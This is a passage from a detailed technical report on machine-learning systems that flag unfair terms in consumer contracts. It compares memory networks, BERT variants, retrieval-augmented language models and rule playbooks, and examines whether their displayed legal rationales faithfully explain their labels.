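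The 2021 study compared the memory networks with the same three kinds of model as the pilot. It reports macro-F1, which here means the F1 score for unfair clauses averaged over ten folds:

| Category | Support vector machine | CNN | LSTM | Memory network, weak supervision | Memory network, strong supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.350 | 0.361 | 0.326 | 0.503 | 0.526 |
| Unilateral change | 0.673 | 0.654 | 0.639 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
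| Content removal | 0.538 | 0.584 | 0.498 | 0.596 | 0.606 |
| Liability | 0.636 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.649 | 0.659 |
| Termination | 0.636 | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.664 | 0.666 |

The gain is large only for arbitration, where the memory network with strong supervision scored 0.165 above the best model without a memory. For content removal, liability and termination, the lead is between 0.02 and 0.03. In the workshop paper, Ruggeri and colleagues write that the memory networks outperformed the other models in every category, but the support vector machine scored higher than both memory networks on unilateral change.

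Strong supervision had little effect on classification scores. Compared with weak supervision, it raised the score by 0.023 for arbitration and lowered it by 0.005 for unilateral change, and the changes for the other categories fell between these two. Ruggeri later wrote that it improved the selection of rationales "without affecting classification performance", which fits these figures.

The arbitration result is uncertain, partly because the corpus has only 106 unfair arbitration clauses. Each fold contained about ten, so a few clauses either way could change a fold's score considerably. Ruggeri and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between folds. They trained three memory networks for each fold, because such networks are known to be unstable, and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. They don't make clear whether the CNN and LSTM had the same advantage.

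Even a reliable gain would not show that the legal content of the rationales was responsible, because the memory network also differs from the other models in its design. For example, it averages its word embeddings. Isolating the effect of the rationales would require comparing the network with a version whose memory is empty or filled with irrelevant sentences, which the study does not do.

### How often the displayed reason was correct

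Ruggeri and colleagues also measured how the networks used their memories, counting only clauses that the experts had marked as unfair. Memory usage is the share of these clauses for which the network used at least one rationale. Coverage is the share for which it used at least one correct rationale, meaning one that the experts had linked to the clause. Coverage precision is coverage calculated only over the clauses for which the network used its memory.

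Precision at *k* is stricter, because a correct rationale must be among the *k* with the highest weights. Mean reciprocal rank takes the reciprocal of the position of the highest-ranked correct rationale for each clause and averages the results. If the positions for three clauses are 1, 2 and 4, it is the average of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, or 0.58.

The study compares the networks with a baseline that shows the category's commonest rationale for every clause. The baseline column below gives the share of clauses for which that rationale was correct:

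| Category | Baseline | Supervision | Memory usage | Coverage | Precision at 1 | Precision at 3 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.698 | Weak | 0.292 | 0.283 | 0.548 | 0.839 | 0.673 |
| | | Strong | 0.547 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 0.897 | 0.876 |
| Unilateral change | 0.837 | Weak | 0.526 | 0.445 | 0.210 | 0.757 | 0.417 |
| | | Strong | 0.872 | 0.805 | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.896 |
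| Content removal | 0.546 | Weak | 0.074 | 0.051 | 0.250 | 0.563 | 0.271 |
| | | Strong | 0.148 | 0.093 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| Liability | 0.676 | Weak | 0.176 | 0.144 | 0.264 | 0.564 | 0.351 |
| | | Strong | 0.174 | 0.145 | 0.321 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| Termination | 0.388 | Weak | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | | Strong | 0.998 | 0.631 | 0.387 | 0.492 | 0.531 |

Strong supervision improved the ranking and made the network more selective. For unilateral change, the top-ranked rationale was correct for 85 percent of the clauses where the network used its memory, up from 21 percent. For arbitration, when the weakly supervised network used its memory, it used 84 percent of the rationales on average, or between six and seven out of eight. Its coverage precision of 0.968 is unimpressive because almost any selection that large would include a correct rationale. With strong supervision,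 the network used 50 percent of the rationales on average and had a coverage precision of 0.914.

The results are much weaker when compared with the baseline. The strongly supervised network's top-ranked rationale scores higher than the baseline for arbitration (0.741 against 0.698) and slightly higher for unilateral change (0.850 against 0.837). It scores the same for termination and much lower for content removal and liability.

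Even this comparison flatters the network, because precision at 1 leaves out every clause for which it used no rationale, while the baseline has to give a reason for all of them. Multiplying the published rates by the number of unfair clauses gives approximate counts for the strongly supervised networks:

| Category | Unfair clauses | Clauses where the network used its memory | Top-ranked rationale correct | Commonest rationale correct |
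|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 106 | 58 | 43 | 74 |
| Unilateral change | 344 | 300 | 255 | 288 |
| Content removal | 216 | 32 | 12 | 118 |
| Liability | 629 | 109 | 35 | 425 |
| Termination | 420 | 419 | 162 | 163 |

Counted this way, the baseline of always showing the most common rationale gives more correct reasons than the network in every category, though by only one clause for termination. These counts treat giving no reason the same as giving a wrong one, but giving none may be better. For arbitration, the network's top-ranked rationale was wrong for only 15 clauses, compared with 32 for the baseline. This doesn't excuse the network's results for liability, where it used no rationale for more than 80 percent of the unfair clauses and its top choice was wrong for two-thirds of the rest.

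Considering the top three rationales instead of only the first does not change the conclusion much. The paper's discussion section says that a correct rationale is among the top three in over half the cases for every category, but the figures are 0.492 for termination and exactly 0.500 for content removal. The study also doesn't include a baseline that is allowed three guesses, which a fair comparison would need.

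Ruggeri and colleagues illustrate the benefits of strong supervision with an Airbnb clause that sends disputes to binding arbitration. The strongly supervised network selected the one rationale that experts had linked to the clause, while the weakly supervised network selected none. The rationale is about arbitration clauses that contain exceptions. The printed clause contains no exception, but it breaks off inside a bracket, and the full version may have one. If the network's input was only the printed text, it must have selected the rationale based on something other than an exception, such as wording that often appears in clauses with this rationale, and the selection would still count as correct.

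These figures measure agreement with the experts' links. Ruggeri and colleagues had announced an expert evaluation but do not report it. In the follow-up, they write that measuring interpretability directly would require human studies, "which we do not have", and offer the memory statistics as a reasonable proxy. In the thesis, Ruggeri calls the statistics a "support tool" for evaluating how a network uses the rationales.

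### When the rationale and the label disagree

Memory precision, another of the study's measures, is more informative about the link between rationales and labels. It is the share of clauses that the network labelled correctly among those for which it used its memory. For termination under strong supervision, memory precision was 0.499 and coverage precision was 0.632, so for at least 13 percent of these clauses the network used a correct reason for unfairness but still labelled the clause fair. For unilateral change, the figure was at least 22 percent.

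In these cases, the network gave a correct rationale a high weight but did not produce the matching label. The rationale may still have raised the output, but not by enough to outweigh the clause's own text or the rest of the summary. The public tool shows rationales only for clauses it labels unfair, so its users would not see these conflicts.

For termination clauses, macro-F1 was about the same whether or not the network used its memory. With weak supervision, memory usage was 0.0 and macro-F1 was 0.664. With strong supervision, the network used at least one rationale for 99.8 percent of unfair clauses, and macro-F1 was 0.666. The weakly supervised network also beat the support vector machine by 0.028, and that gain did not come from any rationale the tool could have displayed.

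This suggests that the rationales contributed little to the termination labels, but it doesn't prove it. A memory usage of 0.0 means that no weight reached the threshold, so the weights could still be above zero. If all 28 termination rationales had a weight of 0.4, none would count as used, but together they could make a larger summary than one rationale with a weight of 0.9. Some evidence suggests that weights below the threshold carry information. In the follow-up, which used 30 of the 100 contracts, the weakly supervised termination network again had a memory usage of zero, but its mean reciprocal rank was 0.499. The correct rationales therefore tended to be near the top of its ranking, although a network that always ranked the most common rationales first could also do fairly well.

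The two networks may also have reached similar F1 scores in different ways. Strong supervision could have produced a network that depends on its memory, like Model B, while weak supervision produced one that uses only the clause, like Model A. Replacing the summary with zeros in each network would reveal this difference, which the F1 scores alone would not. A network that depends on its memory should then score lower.

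All the published memory statistics leave out fair clauses, so they don't show how the strongly supervised network weights rationales for them. Fair clauses have no linked rationales, so the extra penalty does nothing to keep their slot weights low. Ruggeri and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that strong supervision made the termination network overuse its memory. If that network also gives high weights to rationales for most fair clauses, knowing that it used a rationale would barely help predict which label it will choose.

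## The same memory attached to BERT

The CLAUDETTE memory network represented each text by the average of its word embeddings, so it could barely distinguish "with notice" from "without notice". In their follow-up, Ruggeri and colleagues replaced the averages with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a transformer, a neural network that adjusts each word's embedding based on the words around it. Google had already trained it on a large body of general English, so it could learn from fewer contracts than an untrained network. They also tried DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

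The rest of the design stayed almost the same. One transformer encodes the clause and each rationale separately, and the network then weights and combines them as before. The clause still has a direct path to the final classifier, and that path now carries much more information, so the classifier can more easily label a clause without the memory. Ruggeri and colleagues write that they added the memory mainly to produce explanations, not to improve the labels.

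### Loading only a few rationales

A transformer needs a lot of computing power to encode dozens or hundreds of stored texts at every training step. The researchers therefore also tested versions that load only a small sample of these texts for each batch, the group of clauses that the model processes together. For contracts, the sample contained five rationales from the category's list. The model loaded samples this way both during training and when it labelled new clauses.

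Uniform sampling gives every rationale the same chance of selection. Attention-based sampling favours rationales that have had high slot weights. It averages each rationale's weight over only the unfair clauses in the batch, because no rationale applies to the fair ones. Attention-based sampling works badly if a rationale resembles many clauses without helping to classify them.

Loss-gain sampling also takes into account whether the memory helped. It gives rationale *i* the importance gᵢ:

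gᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · exp[L(xⱼ) − L(xⱼ | S)]

Here *n* is the number of unfair clauses in the batch, the sum runs over those clauses, and wⱼᵢ is the slot weight of rationale *i* for clause xⱼ. L(xⱼ | S) is the loss on the clause when the model can use the sample *S*, and L(xⱼ) is the loss without any memory. Attention-based sampling uses the same formula without the exponential factor. Both methods then give each rationale a priority of (gᵢ + ε)^α, where ε is a small number that keeps every priority above zero and α controls how strongly sampling favours important rationales.

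The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so the exponential factor is the probability with the memory divided by the probability without it. In the earlier example of two models that display the same rationale, removing the memory lowered the output from 0.89 to 0.88 for Model A and to 0.38 for Model B. The factor would be 1.01 for Model A and more than 2.3 for Model B, which would show that only Model B relied on its memory.

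This is a causal measure, because it compares the model's performance on the same clause with and without the memory. However, Ruggeri and colleagues use it only to choose samples and do not report its values. Even if reported, the values would be an incomplete test of faithfulness. The factor is the same for every rationale in the sample, so it measures the effect of the memory as a whole, and only the slot weights distinguish one rationale from another. A rationale that pushed the model towards the wrong label would also lower the factor, even though it influenced the output just as much as a helpful one.

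### Results on thirty contracts

To see how the models coped with little training data, the researchers drew 30 of the 100 contracts at random, making sure that each contained an unfair clause of every category. They again used ten-fold cross-validation, so each fold had only four or five unfair arbitration clauses on average. The table gives macro-F1 for the models without a memory and for the strongly supervised versions with all the rationales loaded:

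| Category | Unfair clauses | DistilBERT | DistilBERT with memory | BERT | BERT with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 45 | 0.447 | 0.504 | 0.442 | 0.524 |
| Unilateral change | 89 | 0.635 | 0.609 | 0.547 | 0.541 |
| Content removal | 58 | 0.620 | 0.670 | 0.653 | 0.616 |
| Liability | 161 | 0.670 | 0.686 | 0.653 | 0.630 |
| Termination | 121 | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.724 | 0.740 |

The memory improved both models only in the arbitration category. For content removal, it raised DistilBERT's score by 0.050 and lowered BERT's by 0.037. Ruggeri and colleagues write that the rationales "significantly aid" the models in categories with few examples, but also report that the classification differences were not statistically significant in a paired test over the ten folds.

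Pretraining made a bigger difference than the memory did. DistilBERT without memory beat the older, strongly supervised memory network in four of the five categories, by 0.21 for content removal and 0.09 for termination.

Strong supervision had a much clearer effect on how the models used the rationales. The next table shows this for DistilBERT. For a rough comparison, its last column repeats the commonest-rationale baseline from the study of all 100 contracts:

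| Category | Memory usage, weak | Memory usage, strong | Top rationale correct, weak | Top rationale correct, strong | Commonest rationale correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 0.489 | 0.956 | 0.273 | 0.767 | 0.698 |
| Unilateral change | 0.404 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.809 | 0.837 |
| Content removal | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.431 | 0.546 |
| Liability | 0.497 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.224 | 0.676 |
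| Termination | 0.223 | 1.000 | 0.074 | 0.438 | 0.388 |

With strong supervision, the model used at least one rationale for nearly every unfair clause. Coverage, the share of clauses for which it used a correct rationale, rose significantly in all five categories. But the top-ranked rationale was still correct for only 22 percent of the liability clauses, or about 36 of 161. For another 70 percent, the model gave a correct rationale a weight of at least 0.5 but ranked a wrong one above it. A user who saw the whole list would have to work out which rationale applied.

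In the published examples, DistilBERT without a memory missed the clause "You agree to resolve all disputes with us through arbitration", and both versions with a memory caught it. This doesn't establish that the rationales influenced the label. The strongly supervised version selected exactly the rationale that experts had linked to the clause, but the weakly supervised version barely used its memory and still labelled the clause correctly.

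In the other example, a clause from Linden Lab, the company behind the virtual world Second Life, excludes compensation for suspending or terminating the service. BERT alone missed the clause. The weakly supervised memory version caught it using 17 of 28 rationales, and the strongly supervised one caught it using four, favoring the linked one. (The researchers present this as a liability clause, but the list with 28 entries is the termination list.) These comparisons can't show that a rationale changed the label, because separately trained models can disagree about a single clause by chance.

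### Five random rationales

Ruggeri and colleagues included uniform sampling as a baseline, but it is also an unplanned intervention, because the model loads only five random rationales and must label each clause without the rest. The chance that a particular rationale is loaded ranges from 18 percent for termination, which has 28 rationales, to 71 percent for unilateral change, which has seven. If the label of a termination clause depended on one particular rationale, the model would lack it about four times out of five, and its F1 should fall.

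The scores hardly changed:

| Model and supervision | Rationales loaded | Arbitration | Unilateral change | Content removal | Liability | Termination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, weak | All | 0.494 | 0.565 | 0.639 | 0.664 | 0.705 | 0.613 |
| | Five random | 0.514 | 0.556 | 0.609 | 0.678 | 0.702 | 0.612 |
| DistilBERT, strong | All | 0.504 | 0.609 | 0.670 | 0.686 | 0.737 | 0.641 |
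| | Five random | 0.503 | 0.580 | 0.617 | 0.652 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| BERT, weak | All | 0.477 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.650 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| | Five random | 0.514 | 0.590 | 0.563 | 0.677 | 0.723 | 0.613 |
| BERT, strong | All | 0.524 | 0.541 | 0.616 | 0.630 | 0.740 | 0.610 |
| | Five random | 0.463 | 0.593 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.719 | 0.610 |

For three of the four models, the average over the five categories changed by less than 0.004. The sampling method made little difference either. Across both models, both kinds of supervision and all three methods, the averages ranged from 0.599 to 0.621, and loss-gain sampling did not consistently beat random sampling.

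This suggests that the labels did not depend much on particular rationales. It also means that good labels do not guarantee correct explanations. The model cannot display a correct reason when the sample contains none of the rationales that experts linked to a clause, yet it labelled clauses about as well as before.

The exception is strongly supervised DistilBERT, which lost 0.03 on average when it had only five random rationales. This put it slightly below DistilBERT with no memory, which averages 0.624. It may have learned to rely on particular rationales when it had the full list. But sampling also weakens the supervision, because the extra penalty compares linked rationales with others and can't be applied when the sample contains no linked ones. Strongly supervised BERT showed no such loss.

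The experiment leaves other possibilities open. The models had only random samples of the rationales during training, which would have taught them not to depend on any one rationale. A model trained with the full list could behave differently if someone removed a rationale afterwards. The rationales within a category also overlap, so the model could have used any five termination rationales as a general description of termination clauses. It would then depend on its memory, but not on the particular reason it displayed.

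The intervention changed little for some clauses. Experts linked the Box clause, for example, to seven of the 18 liability rationales, and five rationales chosen at random would include at least one of those seven about 95 percent of the time. Finally, F1 is computed over many clauses, so it could stay the same even if some labels changed from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

*Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023), a larger study of a different kind of system, found a similar pattern. It compared language models given extra knowledge matched to their input with versions given random knowledge in both training and testing. Across 12 datasets, the models with matched knowledge did no better. KnowBert, a version of BERT with added knowledge, scored 69.53 with matched knowledge and 69.25 with random knowledge, a difference much smaller than the variation between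 its runs. This test was harsher than the one on contracts, where even the random rationales came from the right category.

### Correct labels with the wrong evidence

Ruggeri and colleagues also tried their models on claim detection, the task of finding sentences in Wikipedia articles that make a claim about a debate topic. The memory held sentences of evidence, such as study results and expert statements, and annotators had linked some of these to particular claims. It contained 130 sentences for one topic and 642 for four, too many for the transformers to load at once, so the models sampled ten at a time.

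With three topics, DistilBERT scored 0.405 without a memory and 0.454 with weak supervision and ten evidence sentences sampled at random from the memory. The memory held 578 sentences, so each had less than a 2 percent chance of being sampled. If the gain was real, it could rarely have come from the evidence that supported the claim. Under weak supervision, the older memory network also did better with ten random sentences than with the whole collection, whatever the number of topics. The researchers suggest that sampling reduced the noise from irrelevant evidence.

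One example is the claim that natural theories explain religion well enough to make gods superfluous. The annotators had linked it to a passage about Sigmund Freud's psychology of religion. BERT alone missed the claim. BERT with a strongly supervised memory detected it, but the evidence it ranked highest was a statement of the Catholic Church's position that God's existence can be known with certainty.

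That evidence contradicts the claim, though it may still have influenced the label. Ruggeri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on expressions of opinion such as "suggests", "concludes" and "asserts". If so, a stored sentence could have helped because it was worded like a claim, but a reader who saw it displayed as evidence would assume that its content had helped.

### The dispute over attention weights

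Slot weights are a form of attention, the general name for weights that a network computes to set how much each item contributes to a mixture. The items are usually the words of the input, and researchers have often highlighted the words with the highest weights to explain the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice, mostly on networks that read a text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

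For the first of these tests, they removed each word in turn and measured how much the output changed. On film reviews, the correlation between these changes and the attention weights was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then altered the weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling them changed the output by a median of 0.006, and a computer search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and gave almost the same prediction. There were exceptions, such as when a model inferred from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. In those cases, changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words were decisive.

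In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for each text, which might yield weights that no trained model would produce. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding an alternative does not refute the original.

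They then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while using different weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier search. The altered weights were also less informative. A simpler model that classified film reviews using weights supplied from outside scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the altered ones.

Another of their tests applies directly to memory networks. They set all the attention weights equal, retrained the model and checked whether it got worse. F1 for detecting diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706, but F1 for separating business news from world news fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded from cases like the news articles that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". By that standard, the slot weights for contract clauses are doubtful explanations, because DistilBERT did about as well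 with no memory.

Memory networks have one advantage over the models in this debate: they encode each rationale separately, so the weight of the no-notice rationale controls how much of that rationale enters the summary. Jain and Wallace suspected that attention misled readers because the network had already mixed information from the whole text into each word's representation, so a high weight on "waste" could reflect other words. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the weights agreed much better with measures of importance.

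The disadvantage is the direct path, which lets information about the text bypass the weighted mixture. The classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested had no such path.

Training the weights to match human choices does not reliably solve this problem. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a model's attention on words that annotators had marked as showing a sentiment. To test faithfulness, they found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, from highest weight to lowest, to reach it.

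On a collection of sentences about who helps or harms whom, the training reduced the number of checks needed to find the decisive word from more than 8 to about 2 when the prediction was correct. On a collection of news texts with longer marked passages, people preferred the trained weights to the untrained ones more often than the reverse. But finding the decisive word still took about 17 checks, which was worse than chance. The same kind of training made attention faithful in one case and only more plausible in the other, so strong supervision of slot weights could have either result.

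Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, also trained attention to match annotators' choices. The weights came closer to those choices on all three of their datasets, and accuracy fell on only one. They did not measure faithfulness.

Later work supports a middle position. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) finds that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of parts of the input but is not a fail-safe indicator. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

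Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased four small language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent. Two of the models behaved no differently, one showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out, and one seemed to get slightly worse. They measured the increase only over short distances, so it may have been smaller over the longer distances where they looked for effects.

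*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows how to make attention a more reliable guide to which parts of a text influence a model. A transformer computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, and for some models a plain average of them predicted this influence poorly. The researchers deleted random parts of 2,000 training examples, 32 times each, and learned which sets of weights best predicted the effects. On new texts, the resulting formula did about as well as methods that need many deletions for each text. Developers of a clause detector could do something similar by removing rationales for a few hundred clauses and checking whether the slot weights predict how much the output changes.

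Ruggeri and colleagues knew of the dispute and did not claim that their slot weights were faithful. They write that attention counts as an explanation if we define explanation as a "plausible, but not necessarily faithful" reconstruction of how the model decided. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this definition to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who used it in an essay urging people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that anyone who adopts it needs human evaluation to show that the explanations are plausible. The experiments on contracts included none.

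## Language models given retrieved legal material or written rules

CLAUDETTE's memory networks needed labelled contracts to learn to tell unfair clauses from fair ones. A large language model can attempt the task without this training, and users can add legal material to its prompt. The CLAUDETTE team's *LLMs for Unfairness Detection in Consumer Contracts* (Lippi, 2024) suggests that future experiments could put the experts' rationales straight into the prompt or retrieve the relevant ones first.

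Lippi's talk also included a trial without added material, in which Lippi asked Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, about an Amazon clause that lets the company terminate accounts and cancel orders "in its sole discretion". Its answer included sensible objections, such as the lack of any appeal, but cited British regulations on unfair trading and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and did not mention the directive on unfair terms.

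Language models without added material also flag too many clauses. *Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) tested five OpenAI models on CLAUDETTE clauses. GPT-4o found 89 percent of the unfair clauses, but only 29 percent of the clauses it flagged were unfair. For o3-mini, the best of the five, 43 percent of flagged clauses were unfair. Its F1 was 58, compared with 89 for a version of BERT trained on the task. These two scores are not directly comparable, because the published percentages imply that about half of BERT's test clauses were unfair, compared with about a tenth of those given to the OpenAI models. On a test set as balanced as BERT's, o3-mini would have scored about 88.

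Two systems from 2026 give the language model additional material. One retrieves clauses that lawyers have labelled, and the other supplies rules that another language model wrote. Neither uses the experts' rationales.

### Labelled clauses instead of written reasons

In *Retrieval-Augmented Detection of Potentially Abusive Clauses in Chilean Terms of Service*, Löffler, Rey Pizarro and colleagues (2026) describe a browser extension they built for Chilean consumers. They divide potentially abusive clauses into three groups, with 24 categories in total. Illegal clauses contradict an explicit legal rule, dark clauses create such a clear imbalance that the law presumes them unfair, and gray clauses depend on interpretation, mainly of the duty of good faith. The corpus has 100 contracts and 10,029 clauses. Removing clauses of fewer than seven words left 8,755, of which 1,535 were potentially abusive.

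The extension first uses a small model to flag suspicious clauses. For each one, it runs a hybrid search of the knowledge base, matching by both shared words and embedding similarity. A reranker, a model that scores each result's relevance to the flagged clause, then selects up to five of the 15 best candidates. The system puts these clauses and their labels into a prompt that ends with "Etiqueta", Spanish for "label", and a language model completes it. All of this can run on an ordinary laptop.

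The knowledge base therefore contains labelled clauses but no explanations of the labels. The user sees the legal provision that may apply, a brief explanation and some similar clauses from the knowledge base. The system probably uses the label to choose the provision, since the researchers tie most categories to a specific article. They do not say how the system produces the brief explanation. They ask the model only for labels in the classification prompt, so the explanation is probably either fixed text for each category or the result of a separate request.

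Löffler and colleagues suggest that the retrieved clauses "may serve as implicit rationales". Experts then don't have to write reasons, but users have to work out what two clauses have in common. If the extension showed another termination clause beside the one from Academia.edu, the relevant similarity could be the lack of notice, the lack of grounds or just the phrase "sole discretion".

To measure the effect of retrieval, the researchers compared it with prompts that contained the same few examples of each category every time. The table gives macro-F1, averaged over the categories in each group:

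| Method | Illegal | Dark | Gray | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b, five fixed examples per category | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 14b, retrieved examples | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| GPT 5.2, three fixed examples per category | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT 5.2, retrieved examples | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Majority vote of the retrieved clauses | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

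(The retrieval in this table uses embeddings only. Hybrid search gave Qwen3 14b the same average.)

Retrieval raised Qwen3 14b, which is small enough to run locally, almost to the level of GPT 5.2. The majority vote uses no language model and gives each clause the most common label among its retrieved neighbours. It still did slightly better than Qwen3 14b with fixed examples. On the simpler task of flagging suspicious clauses, the vote scored 0.78 and Qwen3 14b with hybrid retrieval scored 0.76. On sorting CLAUDETTE's unfair clauses into their categories, the vote scored 0.917 and Qwen3 14b with retrieval scored 0.948. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from finding similar labelled clauses.

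An error analysis gives some idea of how the retrieved clauses affect the model. With hybrid retrieval, Qwen3 14b missed 117 correct labels. For 33 of these, no retrieved clause had the right label. For the other 84, at least one did, but the model didn't choose that label, often because most of the retrieved clauses had a different one.

One of the missed clauses, from Disney, dealt with price changes and with charging customers for the company's errors. The search found no examples of either problem and returned irrelevant clauses, and the model adopted their labels. Showing those clauses to a user would probably explain the wrong label faithfully. Occasionally, the model chose the correct label although none of the retrieved clauses had it. In those cases, the retrieved clauses shown to the user can hardly explain the label.

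These examples suggest that the retrieved clauses often influence the model. Löffler and colleagues do not test this by removing or replacing individual clauses. The comparison with fixed examples shows that the set of examples matters, but not which clause, if any, produced a given label.

### A playbook written by a model

Another way to help a language model is to improve its instructions. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts with the prompt "Is this clause fair (0) or unfair (1) to the consumer?" A language model uses it to classify 20 CLAUDETTE clauses, summarises its errors and rewrites the prompt, then repeats this with new clauses. Each revision replaces the whole prompt, and the method doesn't track which sentence in the prompt a prediction relied on.

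Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, keep the instructions in separate, numbered rules. In their system, LEDGER, one language model writes a short list of rules, called a playbook, and a cheaper one applies it. For contracts, they used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to write the rules and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to apply them. The second model is frozen, meaning that its internal numbers never change. Its prompt also contains a fixed summary of the law, the policy prompt, which defines three possible labels:

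- Substantively unfair clauses limit liability, or let the company terminate the service, change the contract or remove content on its own.
- Procedurally unfair clauses impose arbitration, a distant court or a foreign law, or treat mere use of the service as acceptance.
- Compliant clauses are all the others.

LEDGER first runs the frozen model with only the policy prompt to see what kinds of errors it makes. On contracts, most of these errors were false alarms. In the later test, for example, the model wrongly flagged 51 percent of the lawful clauses about liability and the scope of the service. LEDGER therefore reserved several places in the playbook for exceptions.

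Each rule has an identifier, a label, a condition for applying it and a condition for not applying it. In the paper's notation, rule *k* applies to clause *x* only if ψₖ⁺(x) = 1 and ψₖ⁻(x) = 0, where ψₖ⁺ is the first condition and ψₖ⁻ the second. The final playbook for contracts has 11 rules, which the table paraphrases. The letter B marks an exception and C a violation:

| Rule | Label | Applies if the clause... | Does not apply if the clause... |
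|---|---|---|---|
| S1.B1 | Compliant | lets users close their own accounts, or says that mutual obligations survive termination | caps liability or lets the provider terminate unilaterally |
| S1.B2 | Compliant | clarifies the scope of the service, or makes users responsible for their own interactions | expressly excludes liability for third parties or service failures |
| S1.B3 | Procedurally unfair | treats continued use after a change as acceptance | tells users to review the terms periodically, or to leave if they disagree |
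| S1.C1 | Substantively unfair | excludes or limits liability for damage, failures, data loss or breaches | only disclaims warranties of accuracy or availability |
| S1.C2 | Substantively unfair | lets the provider suspend or end access at any time or at its sole discretion | is a section heading, or cancels only specific prohibited transactions |
| S1.C3 | Substantively unfair | lets the provider change terms or prices alone, or makes users check for changes | only explains the reasons for updates, or advises users to cancel if they reject them |
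| S1.C4 | Substantively unfair | lets the provider remove or block content at any time or at its discretion | sets rules on eligibility or conduct |
| S2.B1 | Compliant | gives secondary details about disputes, such as how to opt out of arbitration | contains the main duty to arbitrate |
| S2.C1 | Procedurally unfair | contains the main agreement to individual arbitration | is a section title, or explains survival or institutional rules |
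| S2.C2 | Procedurally unfair | requires a court the company chose, or a law without home-country consumer protections | names courts that are not exclusive |
| S2.C3 | Procedurally unfair | treats mere browsing or use as acceptance of the terms | requires explicit consent |

The prompt instructs the frozen model to check the exceptions in section 1 (S1.B1 to S1.B3) first, then the violations in section 1, then the exceptions and violations in section 2. If no rule applies, the model should fall back on the policy prompt. An exception usually makes a clause compliant, but it can instead move the clause to the milder kind of unfairness, as S1.B3 does.

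The Academia.edu clause lets the company end the service at its sole discretion and without notice. None of the three exceptions in section 1 applies, and neither does the first violation rule, which is about liability. The next rule, S1.C2, does apply, so the model should label the clause substantively unfair and cite it.

Some clauses are harder to match to a rule. Juttu and colleagues quote terms in which the website Plagramme says it can change them at its sole discretion, asks users to check for updates, and tells them not to use the site if they disagree. Rule S1.C3 covers the first two parts, but the third arguably triggers the rule's exclusion. Rule S1.B3 also excludes such clauses. On a literal reading no rule applies, so the model should fall back on the policy prompt, which treats unilateral changes as unfair. A language model might just as easily cite S1.C3, and a user could not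 tell that the exclusion should have prevented this.

### The rules as legal reasons

The playbook includes rationales for fair clauses, which the CLAUDETTE knowledge base lacked. When the frozen model labels a clause fair and cites S1.B1, for example, a reader can check whether the clause gives users the right to close their accounts. If it doesn't, the model has probably made a mistake.

The rules for unfair clauses are less informative. CLAUDETTE's experts distinguished 28 reasons why a termination clause may be unfair, whereas the playbook has one rule for the whole category. A user who sees S1.C2 cited therefore learns little more than that the clause is about unilateral termination. The rule doesn't mention notice, although missing notice was one of the two faults the experts found in the Academia.edu clause.

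Other parts of the rules have no legal meaning. S1.C2 excludes section headings, and S2.C1 excludes section titles. The rule-writing model probably added these exclusions because headings appear as separate items in the data and annotators did not mark them as unfair. The exclusions help the frozen model reproduce the annotators' labels but are not useful to a consumer as explanations.

The exclusion in S1.C3 is legally doubtful. It covers clauses that advise users to cancel if they reject an update, whether or not the company gives notice. The Chilean scheme has a category for clauses that let a company change its terms without notice and leave consumers no option but to stop using the service. The playbook therefore accepts advice to cancel as an excuse, although the Chilean lawyers treat having no other option as part of the problem. Chilean and EU law may differ here, but a lawyer should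 check the exclusion before anyone uses the rule. Badhe and Tiwari recommend that experts review playbooks before deployment, and reviewing 11 rules would not take long.

### How LEDGER decides which rules to keep

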